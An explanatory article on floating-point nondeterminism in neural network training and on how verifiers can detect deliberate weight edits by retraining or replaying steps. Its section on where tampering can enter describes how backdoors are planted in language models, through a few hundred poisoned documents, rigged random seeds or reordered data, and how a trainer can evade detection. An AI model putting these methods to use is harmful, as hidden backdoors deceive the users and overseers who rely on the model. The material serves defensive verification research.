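# Run-to-run divergence in neural network training and whether it can hide deliberate weight edits

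## What it means to check a model by retraining it

Training a neural network sets its weights, the very large number of adjustable numbers in the mathematical function it computes. Two people who train the same network on the same data with the same program usually end up with different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them and the rounding varies between runs. This run-to-run divergence hardly matters to most users, since both networks may do their task equally well, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to check a published model by retraining it. The retrained weights usually won't match the published ones even if the developer was honest, so a deliberate change to the weights might pass for a rounding difference.

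Training usually begins from weights that the program draws at random. The program takes a small portion of the training data, a batch, and measures how wrong the network's outputs are on it; this measure is the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a training step. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version as

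W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W_i stands for all the weights after step i, and ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the average loss on the batch with respect to each weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the shift. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, so a rounding difference at step 10 is already part of the starting point of step 11.

Open-1B, a language model from the company Gensyn, is small by current standards. It has 1.61 billion weights, and each step in the main phase of its training used 4.72 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *Open-1B*).

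Training deliberately uses random numbers to set the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. A computer produces these numbers with a formula, and the random seed is the number that starts the formula. With the same seed, on the same machine and software, the program produces the same starting weights and data order. Long runs also periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Ideally, a checkpoint also includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the updates. The optimizer often keeps running averages of past gradients, and exactly resuming the run requires them. Gensyn published a checkpoint of Open-1B for every 100 steps.

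### Why a file hash is not enough

Most people who use a model did not train it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that pays a larger company to adapt a 70-billion-weight language model to its teaching material. The company could add data that spreads misinformation, or cut the training short to save money. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. In every case, the file of numbers the start-up receives would look normal. Testing the model is of limited help, because a backdoor shows up only if a test happens to include the trigger.

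People who download free weights are in much the same position, but their options depend on what the developer releases. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek release the final weights but withhold some or all of the data and methods. Projects such as OLMo and Pythia, which Donaghy and colleagues classify as open-source, also release the data and the training recipe. An outside verifier, meaning anyone who checks that the weights came from the declared data, code and settings, has the materials to retrain the model only for the open-source projects.

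Developers already offer a simpler assurance, the file hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. NVIDIA publishes models with a signed list of hashes that covers every file. Users can recompute the hashes to check that nobody has altered the files since NVIDIA signed them. But if an employee or an intruder plants a backdoor before the signing, the hashes will still match, because they were computed from the backdoored files.

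Signing a model during training lets users check that it was not changed between the developer and the download site, but not what the developer did to it. The makers of signing tools acknowledge this limit. When Google (2025) launched one such tool, it promised users a model they can trust, assuming that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, observe that public model-sharing sites give no indication that an upload matches what its makers intended during training. Google (2023) had earlier listed a compromised training process among the attacks that signing does not address, and proposed signed records of how each model was built. Such a record is still someone's claim about the training, and retraining is a way to test it.

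### Why the same sum gives different answers

If a reproduction, a second run that follows the declared recipe, ended in exactly the same weights, the verifier could just compare two hashes. The obstacle is that the result of adding numbers on a computer can depend on the order in which they are added. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, and they round each result to fit. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a toy format of three decimal digits, in which 1230 plus 23.4 makes 1250, because 1253.4 has too many digits to store. In the same format, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1230, because the result is rounded back to 1230 after each 4 is added. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1238, which rounds to 1240.

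Real computers carry more digits but have the same problem. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues give a less extreme example using 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. A program that adds these numbers with 32 bits of precision and then rounds the total to 16 bits gets 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another. The true sum is almost exactly halfway between these results, so a difference in the last bit of the 32-bit total can change which way it rounds.

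The same program can add numbers in a different order each time it runs. Nearly all training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of workers and then combine the partial totals. If each worker adds its part as soon as it finishes, the order depends on timing, which varies with small things such as how long a read from memory takes. This also happens on ordinary processors. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different answers, which all agreed to fifteen digits. When the program forced a fixed order, all ten answers were the same. Different models of chip also add in different orders, regardless of timing, because they have different numbers of computing units and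 the software divides the work to suit.

Timing can change the results of only some of the computations in training. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got the same bits every time, and the usual forward pass of a language model, which computes an output from an input, does not depend on which worker finishes first. But training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. For this pass, *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the widely used training library PyTorch, lists the fast routines for attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another) as nondeterministic by default.

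A single addition routine whose result depends on the order in which it adds numbers can be enough to make training runs diverge. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject, with identical inputs and one such routine as the only source of variation. After ten passes through the data, they had 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss. Such differences can grow as training continues. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge.

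Programmers can switch many of these routines off, which usually slows the computation. The computation is then deterministic, meaning it gives the same bits every time on the same machine and software. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. NVIDIA offers both for sums in one of its GPU libraries. By default, the library adds numbers in a fixed order on a given GPU. Making the result identical on every GPU takes 20 to 30 percent longer for large sums.

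Chips differ in more than how they compute sums. One chip may compute a × b + c with a single rounding where another rounds twice, and a CPU and a GPU may draw different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and got different results on each. A verifier often has different hardware from the developer's, so deterministic settings are not enough to make the training repeatable unless both sides use special libraries for reproducible arithmetic.

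### Where tampering can enter

A planted edit is a deliberate, undeclared change to a model's weights, made during or after training. In the simplest case, the developer trains the model as declared, then alters the finished weights and publishes the result. Subtracting the unedited final checkpoint from the released weights would reveal the edit, but a developer who means to deceive will not publish that checkpoint.

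An edit made through undeclared data or steps during training is better hidden, because it comes from real gradient updates, and very little data may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included a few poisoned documents. Every model trained with 250 such documents learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. A trainer may also change the procedure along with the data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, treat this as the harder case and show that such a trainer can easily evade established methods for finding backdoors in finished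 models.

Retraining can reveal only what the developer left out of the declared data and training procedure. If the 250 poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, a faithful reproduction will learn the backdoor too. Comparing the two models will not reveal it, so someone still has to read the data.

A trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is possible for certain simple networks, even when the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the training data and the random draws. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable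 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to a class of deep networks, again changing only how the trainer generates the random numbers for the first layer. Their theorem requires the first layer to stay fixed at its random values throughout training, so it does not cover ordinary language models.

Data order can belong under this heading too, since it normally follows from the seed. Jia and colleagues note in their study of outsourced training that, in the extreme case, an attacker can create a backdoor merely by reordering the examples. This is awkward for a verifier because a reproduction from the rigged random numbers will agree with the released model as well as any honest reproduction would.

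### Three checks and two kinds of error

A verifier can mistakenly reject an honest model (a false alarm) or accept a tampered one (a miss). Which mistake is more likely depends on the tolerance, the largest reproduction error the verifier will accept. The reproduction error is the distance between the recorded weights and the weights the verifier recomputes. It is commonly measured as a straight-line distance, treating each set of weights as a point in space.

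Suppose, for example, that honest reproductions of a model land between 9 and 11 units from the released weights. A verifier who sets the tolerance at 11 never raises a false alarm, but passes any edit that leaves the distance at 11 or less. Lowering the tolerance to 9.5 would catch more edits but also reject many honest developers. The verifier's accuracy therefore depends on the spread of honest results relative to the size of the edit, and the available checks differ mainly in how much of that spread they allow.

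In endpoint comparison, the verifier retrains the model from scratch and compares the result with the released model. This requires the data and the recipe but no checkpoints. The verifier must repeat the entire training run, however, and the two models can drift apart throughout it. The natural baseline for judging the distance between them is the reference distance, which is the distance between two models that different people trained independently with the same recipe.

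Step replay redoes one or a few training steps from a saved checkpoint and compares the result with the next saved state. In the proof-of-learning protocol of Jia and colleagues, the developer saves the weights every k steps and logs which examples went into each step. The verifier redoes the k steps from one saved state and accepts if the result lies within a tolerance δ of the next. The right δ depends on the hardware, the network, the dataset and k, so it needs calibrating for each case. Rounding differences build up over only k steps because every replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint. The verifier can also reduce computation by replaying only some of the steps, but may then miss a step where the weights were edited.

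Exact bit comparison sets the tolerance to zero. It works only if the verifier's computation reproduces the developer's bit for bit, either through bitwise reproducible arithmetic or, as Srivastava and colleagues propose, because the developer logs which way certain numbers rounded and the verifier copies those choices. The two sides can then compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds where the runs first diverged, in about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step of Open-1B's training, along with software that lets anyone redo a single step on a home computer. With rounding differences eliminated, even a one-bit mismatch means tampering or a fault.

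Researchers disagree about which of these checks can catch a planted edit. Some think finished models vary too much between honest runs for an endpoint comparison to reveal a small change. Others think edits leave patterns that honest variation does not, and can cite an experiment in which Jia and colleagues compared short stretches of training across several servers and identified 99.6 percent of the malicious ones. Supporters of step replay agree that finished models differ, but argue that single steps differ so little that a verifier can check them with a tight tolerance. The strictest view is that any tolerance could hide an edit, so developers must eliminate the variation.

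## How rounding differences grow into different networks

Rounding changes the weights very little in any one training step, but the differences grow quickly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports three training runs of a language model with one billion weights. The runs shared the same starting weights, seed, code and settings. After one step, the weights of two runs differed by 2.5 millionths of their overall size. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2 percent, more than 7,000 times as large. The difference was nearly the same whether the two runs shared a machine or used separate machines with the same type of GPU. Every step adds new rounding differences, and training can also amplify existing ones.

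### What one training step does to a difference

Because each training step starts from the result of the last, a training run is what mathematicians call an iterated map. They have standard tools for working out whether two nearby starting points of such a map move together or apart. Suppose that two runs use the same batches, and that the second run's weights differ from the first's by a small amount d. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives the difference after the next step:

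d_i = d_{i−1} − η · [∇L(W_{i−1} + d_{i−1}) − ∇L(W_{i−1})]

The bracket contains the difference between the two runs' gradients. When d is small, this is roughly d multiplied by the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights change. For a network with a single weight and curvature c, the formula becomes

d_i ≈ (1 − ηc) · d_{i−1}

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the factor in brackets is 0.5, and each step halves the difference between the runs. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, so both runs overshoot the bottom of the valley, and the difference between them changes sign and grows by half. If the curvature is −5, the factor is 1.5. Negative curvature means that the loss bends downward, as on the top of a ridge, so runs on either side of the top move apart. In general, a difference grows when the curvature is negative or greater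 than 2/η, and shrinks when it is between zero and 2/η.

The effect of a small difference depends on when it arises, as a loss with two valleys shows. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the example L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which has a ridge at w = 0 and valley floors at w = −1 and w = 1. The curvature is −1 on the ridge and 2 on the valley floors, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a small difference grows by 10 percent per step near the ridge and shrinks by 20 percent per step near a floor. Two runs that start a millionth to the left and right of the ridge take about 150 steps to reach opposite valleys, and then stop moving apart. If a run has already settled on a valley floor, a change of a millionth dies away.

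A real network has a curvature for every pair of weights, and the table of these numbers is the Hessian, H. The rule becomes d_i ≈ (I − ηH) · d_{i−1}, where I is the matrix that leaves a difference unchanged. Along certain directions, H multiplies a difference by a single number, the curvature in that direction, so the one-weight rule applies to each of these directions separately. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, prove that, under the simple update rule above, a small difference along any of these directions grows if the curvature is below zero or above 2/η.

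The factors multiply over many steps. If the growth rate stayed constant, a difference of initial size d₀ would reach d₀ · e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate per step. Researchers call training chaotic when this exponent is positive, which means that nearby runs separate exponentially. Real training may not sustain such a rate, because the directions of growth change from step to step and a difference that grows in one step may shrink in the next. The approximation also fails once the two runs are far enough apart that the curvature differs between them.

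Herrmann and colleagues computed the whole Hessian at every training step, which is practical only for very small networks. For most of training they found almost no curvature above 2/η, so nearly all the growth came from negative curvature. When they removed the directions of growth from each update, the networks learned much less well, which suggests that developers cannot filter out this sensitivity without losing much of what training achieves. Larger curvatures can matter in other settings. In experiments that Farid reviews, which used the entire dataset at every step, the greatest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

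### One bit in one weight

Researchers noticed this sensitivity long before today's large networks. In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained small networks on simple functions with backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient. The overall size of the starting weights strongly affected how much the training time varied. In further experiments without randomness, the outcome was extremely sensitive to the exact starting weights.

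Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to classify small photographs. They then repeated the training with one bit changed in one starting weight, the smallest change a computer can represent and a difference of less than a billionth. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74 and 25.56 percent. After three passes, they were 41.27 and 30.85 percent. By the end of training, they were nearly equal again, at 90.12 and 90.0 percent.

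Networks with equal accuracy still made different predictions. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks with different one-bit changes, pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.6 percent of the test images. When they varied the starting weights, data order and every other source of randomness together, the figure was 10.7 percent. Varying only the low-level rounding in NVIDIA's software library gave 10.5 percent. After a change of any size at the start, later training largely determines how different the finished networks will be.

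In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change never altered a test prediction, and the two runs stayed extremely close throughout. Adding one hidden layer made the spread in the final loss more than 10,000 times larger. This fits the curvature calculation, because the loss of a linear model has no negative curvature and so no ridges where runs could separate.

### Perturbing one of two identical copies

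Summers and Dinneen changed the weight before the first step. To find out how the sensitivity varies over a run, Altıntaş, Kwok, Raffel and Rolnick designed the spawn-and-perturb experiment in *The Butterfly Effect*. It has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, with either random weights or weights already trained on another task.
2. Train it up to a chosen moment.
3. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
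4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random alterations to the images and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart the finished networks are.

Without the perturbation, the two copies ended up exactly the same, so any difference between them must come from the perturbation. The researchers gave the size of each perturbation relative to the size of the network's random starting weights. Some perturbations pointed in a random direction, while others followed the gradient on one extra batch, as if one copy had taken a small additional training step.

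They compared the finished networks in several ways, beginning with the straight-line distance between the weights. A second measure is the loss barrier, which tests whether two networks lie in the same valley, or basin, of the loss. It comes from mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture:

barrier = the largest value of L(αW + (1−α)W′) − αL(W) − (1−α)L(W′), for α between 0 and 1

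If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 but averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 1.1, the barrier between them is at least 1. A barrier close to zero means the networks have linear mode connectivity. Researchers take this as a sign that the networks share a basin, and it could also serve as a test for planted edits.

Both measures can mislead because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves many weights but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The researchers therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the barrier again. They also compared the networks' representations, the numbers that the last block of layers produces for a given input. This comparison can reveal differences in how two networks process an image even when they give the same answer.

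The main tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 25,000 steps. Perturbations of 0.01 percent of the initial weights' size, applied at the start of training, produced large barriers. So did the single-weight change mentioned earlier, which is much smaller than the effect of ordinary hardware rounding. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might lower them, but the networks' representations also differed more when the barriers were higher. This suggests the networks had learned to process images differently rather than being reordered versions of each other.

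The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied just 0.5 percent of the way through training, about 125 steps in. At that point the learning rate was still rising from its low initial value, as it does in most training recipes. Halfway through the run, only perturbations of about 10 percent of the initial weights' size still produced a barrier. A slower rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network both reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it.

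At the start of training, random perturbations and those along a gradient both led to high barriers. Later, the networks tolerated random perturbations better than those along a gradient. An edit made through undeclared training steps would follow gradients, so experiments with random noise may underestimate its effect on the rest of the run.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also perturbed one of two identical runs, by 10⁻⁷, and found a similar turning point. For ResNet-20, the sensitive phase ended after roughly 100 to 500 steps, which agrees well with the 125 steps above. For VGG-16, another image classifier, it lasted until about step 2,500. A substantial barrier appeared between the VGG-16 networks only if the perturbation came before that point and the networks were compared after it. Two runs heading for different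 basins can therefore still look alike early in training.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

Many developers start with an already trained network and fine-tune it, training it further on a narrower task. *The Butterfly Effect* found that these already trained networks tolerated much larger perturbations than randomly initialized ones. One test used ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, trained on one set of photographs and then fine-tuned on another. Perturbations of up to 1 percent of the initial weights' size left no measurable barrier.

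The weights still moved far apart. The smallest perturbation in this test, 0.001 percent of the initial weights' size, left the perturbed and unperturbed networks 39.4 units apart after fine-tuning. A perturbation 1,000 times larger left them 40.4 units apart. Even when the perturbation came a tenth of the way through fine-tuning, the distance was about 38. Despite these distances, the barrier showed that the networks had stayed in the same basin. In fine-tuned language models, weight distance and barrier had little or no correlation.

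More pre-training does not always make fine-tuning more stable. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the model with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with one billion weights, on mathematics problems. They suspect that very long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it more easily, but they did not test this.

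### Noise that continues later in training

Summers and Dinneen had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about timing. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let a source of randomness such as the data order vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness was present from the start. Delaying the randomness further reduced the spread only gradually.

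The two findings can both be right because the experiments differ. Altıntaş and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training. When Altıntaş and colleagues compared the two methods, continuing randomness produced barriers at least as high as a single perturbation did. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and two networks can share a basin but still give different answers on individual images. A late change may therefore be too small to move a network to another basin but still affect its accuracy.

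Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they earn, gives another reason for caution about later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often it admitted that it had failed. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch, which affects the order of additions. Across six settings, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19 to 85 percent, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 33 to 46 percent. Repeating a run with the same setting gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five attempts.

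The runs could also separate halfway through. Feng and colleagues restored the complete training state at step 150 of 300 and changed only the random numbers used to generate the model's later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with rates between 11 and 88 percent, though the typical spread was much smaller. The new random numbers were a much larger disturbance than rounding, so this does not prove that rounding alone would separate runs so late. But in reinforcement learning, a small change in the weights can alter the model's answers, which become its next training data. The two copies in the spawn-and-perturb experiment always received the same data, so their rapid fall in sensitivity may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

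### Is the growth exponential?

Researchers also disagree about how quickly runs separate. Herrmann and colleagues report that the distance between perturbed networks grows exponentially early in training and more slowly as performance levels off. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş and colleagues tracked the weight distance and the barrier over whole runs and found that neither grew exponentially.

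Herrmann and colleagues used tiny networks, one with only 20 hidden neurons, on small images of digits and clothing. They calculated Lyapunov exponents from the curvature, and these were positive early in training and then fell toward zero. They also perturbed the starting weights by a total distance of 0.1 and trained the networks. In their main example, this distance grew only to about 1. It kept rising even after the accuracy had stopped improving, roughly following √(at² + bt), where a and b are constants. The at² term describes a steady drift, which eventually dominates, and the bt term describes a random walk. Smaller perturbations gave more erratic results, which they attribute to numerical error.

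Altıntaş and colleagues used larger networks and a wide range of perturbation sizes, and the distance curves for all those sizes nearly coincided. If the linear approximation held, a perturbation 1,000 times smaller would stay 1,000 times smaller throughout, so the approximation must have failed by the time the distances became visible on the graph. An early exponential phase could therefore have occurred without showing clearly in the curves.

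A phase of exponential growth does occur in at least one setting. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, using the whole dataset at every step. They then changed each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and compared the two training runs. At a high learning rate, the distance between the networks nearly doubled at each step for about 30 steps and then levelled off. At low learning rates, they found no exponential growth.

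The language-model runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* followed a similar course over a longer time. In the first 100 steps, the distance between runs grew at an average rate equivalent to doubling about every eight steps, although some of this growth came from new rounding differences. Growth then slowed sharply, and the distance at the end of a full run was only about 70 times the distance at step 100. If small differences in ResNet-20 also doubled every eight steps, a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than another would grow to the larger one's starting size in about 80 steps. That is 0.3 percent of the run, too short to notice on a graph of the whole run.

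The two papers therefore probably do not conflict on the main point, because neither found exponential growth that lasts through training. It is still uncertain whether ordinary image classifiers go through a brief exponential phase at ordinary learning rates. Measuring the distance at each of the first few hundred steps, for perturbations of several sizes, would settle this.

### What this means for a verifier

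For a verifier, the timing of a difference matters as much as its size. Someone who reproduces a run from the beginning gains little by matching the developer's arithmetic almost exactly, since one wrong digit in the first step can lead to a different basin. Because training amplifies early differences, a verifier also cannot infer the size of an early edit from the final distance between the networks. In the ResNet-50 test, a thousandfold increase in the perturbation changed that distance by less than 3 percent.

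An edit to the finished weights stays exactly as large as the developer made it, because no further training amplifies it. In an endpoint comparison, however, the verifier must look for it among rounding differences that have been growing since the first training step.

Step replay avoids most of this growth, but the error that builds up during a replay probably also depends on the stage of training. Small differences grow more slowly later in training, so a tolerance loose enough for replays of the first few hundred steps of an unedited run could be too loose later and might let an edit through. Verifiers should therefore measure the replay error of unedited runs at several stages of training.

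## How much honest runs differ

Two honest runs of an image classifier can end with weights almost as far apart as those of two unrelated models and disagree on one test image in twenty, yet have nearly the same accuracy. The divergence a verifier must allow for therefore depends on whether it compares weights, answers to single inputs or benchmark scores.

### Distances between weights

Jia and colleagues tested how closely a verifier can reproduce a run under their proof-of-learning protocol, using two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on photographs in 10 classes and the much deeper ResNet-50 on photographs in 100 classes. Each run made 200 passes through 50,000 images, or about 78,000 steps.

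They first trained models independently, with different starting weights and data orders, to get a reference distance, which averaged 71.4 units for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. They then repeated runs with the same starting weights and data order, so that only hardware and software noise could make the results differ. The table gives the reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance. For single steps, the error used is the largest in the run.

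| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The full run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |
| A single step from a checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A full rerun of ResNet-20 ended about 68 units from the original. Although the verifier knew the exact starting weights and data order, this rerun was only 4.5 percent closer to the original than a model that someone else had trained from scratch. Replaying a single step gave an error of roughly 0.07 units, but the uncertainty in the single-step figures is as large as the figures, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Replaying a whole pass through the data (390 steps) gave a much smaller error than a full rerun, and for ResNet-20 the error was even smaller than that of a full rerun with deterministic operations.

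Jia and colleagues wanted a tolerance above the honest reproduction error and below the reference distance. For single steps, the gap between these limits is almost the whole reference distance, but for a full rerun of ResNet-20 it is about 3 units. The reference distance is a sensible upper limit for judging whether a model came from a different run, but it is of little use for detecting planted edits, which can be far smaller.

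The ratio for ResNet-50 depends heavily on the measure of distance, so its lower value does not show that larger networks are easier to reproduce. The full rerun of ResNet-50 reached 0.903 of the reference value when distance was the sum of the absolute differences between weights, but only 0.383 when it was based on the angle between the two sets of weights. For ResNet-20, the ratio changed much less, from 0.974 to 0.914. The ratios may also be below 1 partly because the reruns shared starting weights, while the independently trained models did not.

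Jia and colleagues explain the large error of full reruns with a simple model in which every training step adds a small random error z to the weights. If these errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the entropy of the run, a measure of uncertainty about the path the weights will take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of likely paths grows exponentially. They conclude that nobody can exactly reproduce a long run. But this holds only if z is random, and fully deterministic training has no such randomness. The theorem also describes how many paths are likely, not how far apart they end, so it does not by itself predict a figure like 0.955.

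### Why deterministic settings fell short

Without any noise, the reruns would have matched the originals exactly, so the error of 0.569 means that the deterministic settings left some noise in the ResNet-20 runs. For ResNet-50, the settings made no measurable difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that PyTorch's deterministic operations probably did not cover the main source of randomness in the larger network. This explanation fits the sensitivity of early training, since one uncontrolled source of noise can make two runs diverge.

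The partial improvement for ResNet-20 is harder to explain. The remaining noise may have entered later in the run, when disturbances have less effect. But the deterministic settings also lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, several times the usual spread between runs of such networks. This suggests that the settings changed the training in some way beyond rounding, so part of the drop from 0.955 to 0.569 may not reflect a reduction in noise.

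Training can be fully deterministic, at least for small networks. *mlf-core* (2021) trained a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits five times on a CPU, on one GPU and on several GPUs. Only a setup that forced deterministic algorithms gave identical results on all three. The unperturbed copies in the spawn-and-perturb experiment also matched exactly. The ResNet-50 result therefore reflects incomplete settings and does not show that exact repetition is impossible on a single machine.

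### Rounding noise and random seeds

A developer could publish the seed and the data order but leave rounding uncontrolled. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this would help by separating two kinds of noise. Algorithmic noise comes from random choices in the training procedure, such as the starting weights, the data order and random alterations to the images. Implementation noise comes from the order in which the hardware and software add numbers. The researchers trained image classifiers with each kind alone and with both, usually ten times per condition.

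Two ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet disagreed on 14.68 percent of the test images when they differed only in implementation noise, and on 14.89 percent when they differed only in algorithmic noise. Average accuracy was about 76.6 percent in every condition, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points. In most of the other networks, algorithmic noise caused somewhat more disagreement and larger weight distances, but implementation noise still had a substantial effect.

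For the ResNets, combining the two kinds of noise produced about as much disagreement as either one alone, or only slightly more. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, had already found that with all seeds fixed, GPU noise alone produced nearly 74 percent of the usual standard deviation in accuracy and more than 80 percent in loss. Publishing the seed and data order is necessary for an exact reproduction, but it does little to make the finished model predictable unless the arithmetic is also reproduced exactly.

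How much runs differ also depends on the network's design. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, a small network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points across runs. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, reduced it to 0.30. A tolerance that suits one network may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same data and hardware.

Changing the chip can remove implementation noise. Google's TPUs compute in a fixed order by design, and runs on them with fixed seeds showed no variation in accuracy. But the results depended on the order of the data within a batch. In one test, the researchers put all 50,000 training images in a single batch, so their order would not matter in exact arithmetic. Models that received the images in different orders still gave different predictions, because the chip added the same numbers in a different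 sequence.

### The cost of deterministic training

Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much deterministic settings slow training by comparing GPU time for 100 training steps in deterministic and ordinary modes. On NVIDIA's V100, deterministic mode took 1 percent longer for MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and 85 percent longer for VGG-19, a much heavier one. On the older P100, the slowest of the ten networks took 111 percent longer.

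The largest slowdown came from a six-layer test network in which the researchers varied the size of the filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides over an image. With the largest filters, deterministic training took 7.46 times as long as ordinary training on the P100, 2.41 times as long on the V100 and 1.96 times as long on the T4. The researchers report the P100 result as a 746 percent overhead, but that includes the original running time, so the extra time was 646 percent.

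The slowdown occurs because the software normally chooses the fastest of many routines for each operation, while the deterministic mode limits it to a smaller set. Summers and Dinneen had estimated that switching off the nondeterministic routines in NVIDIA's library would slow training by about 15 percent. All these measurements used image classifiers on chips from 2016 to 2018, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test training spread over many machines. The slowdown varied widely with the network and the chip, but these results cannot be used to estimate it for a large language model trained today.

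### Equal accuracy, different answers

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two equally accurate models disagree. Zhuang and colleagues take their definition from Milani Fard and colleagues (2016):

churn(f₁, f₂) = the fraction of test inputs x for which f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)

Churn can be high while accuracy hardly changes, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. Suppose a test contains 10,000 images. Every network gives the same answers on 9,000 of them and has an independent 50 percent chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. For any two networks, one will be right and the other wrong on about 500 images, or 5 percent of the test. But each network will nearly always get close to 500 of the 1,000 right, with a standard deviation of about 16 images, so accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points.

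In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. The 60,000 networks trained for 64 passes through the data had an average accuracy of 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst were 1.4 points apart.

To find out whether the best networks were better or just lucky, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks with the highest accuracy on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the rest on the other half, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images.

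The errors on different images were also nearly independent. In one pair of images, 36.2 percent of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7 percent the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would be expected to get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Only five of the about 50 million possible pairs of test images differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

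If errors are independent, the spread in accuracy follows from how often networks get each image wrong:

variance of accuracy = (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

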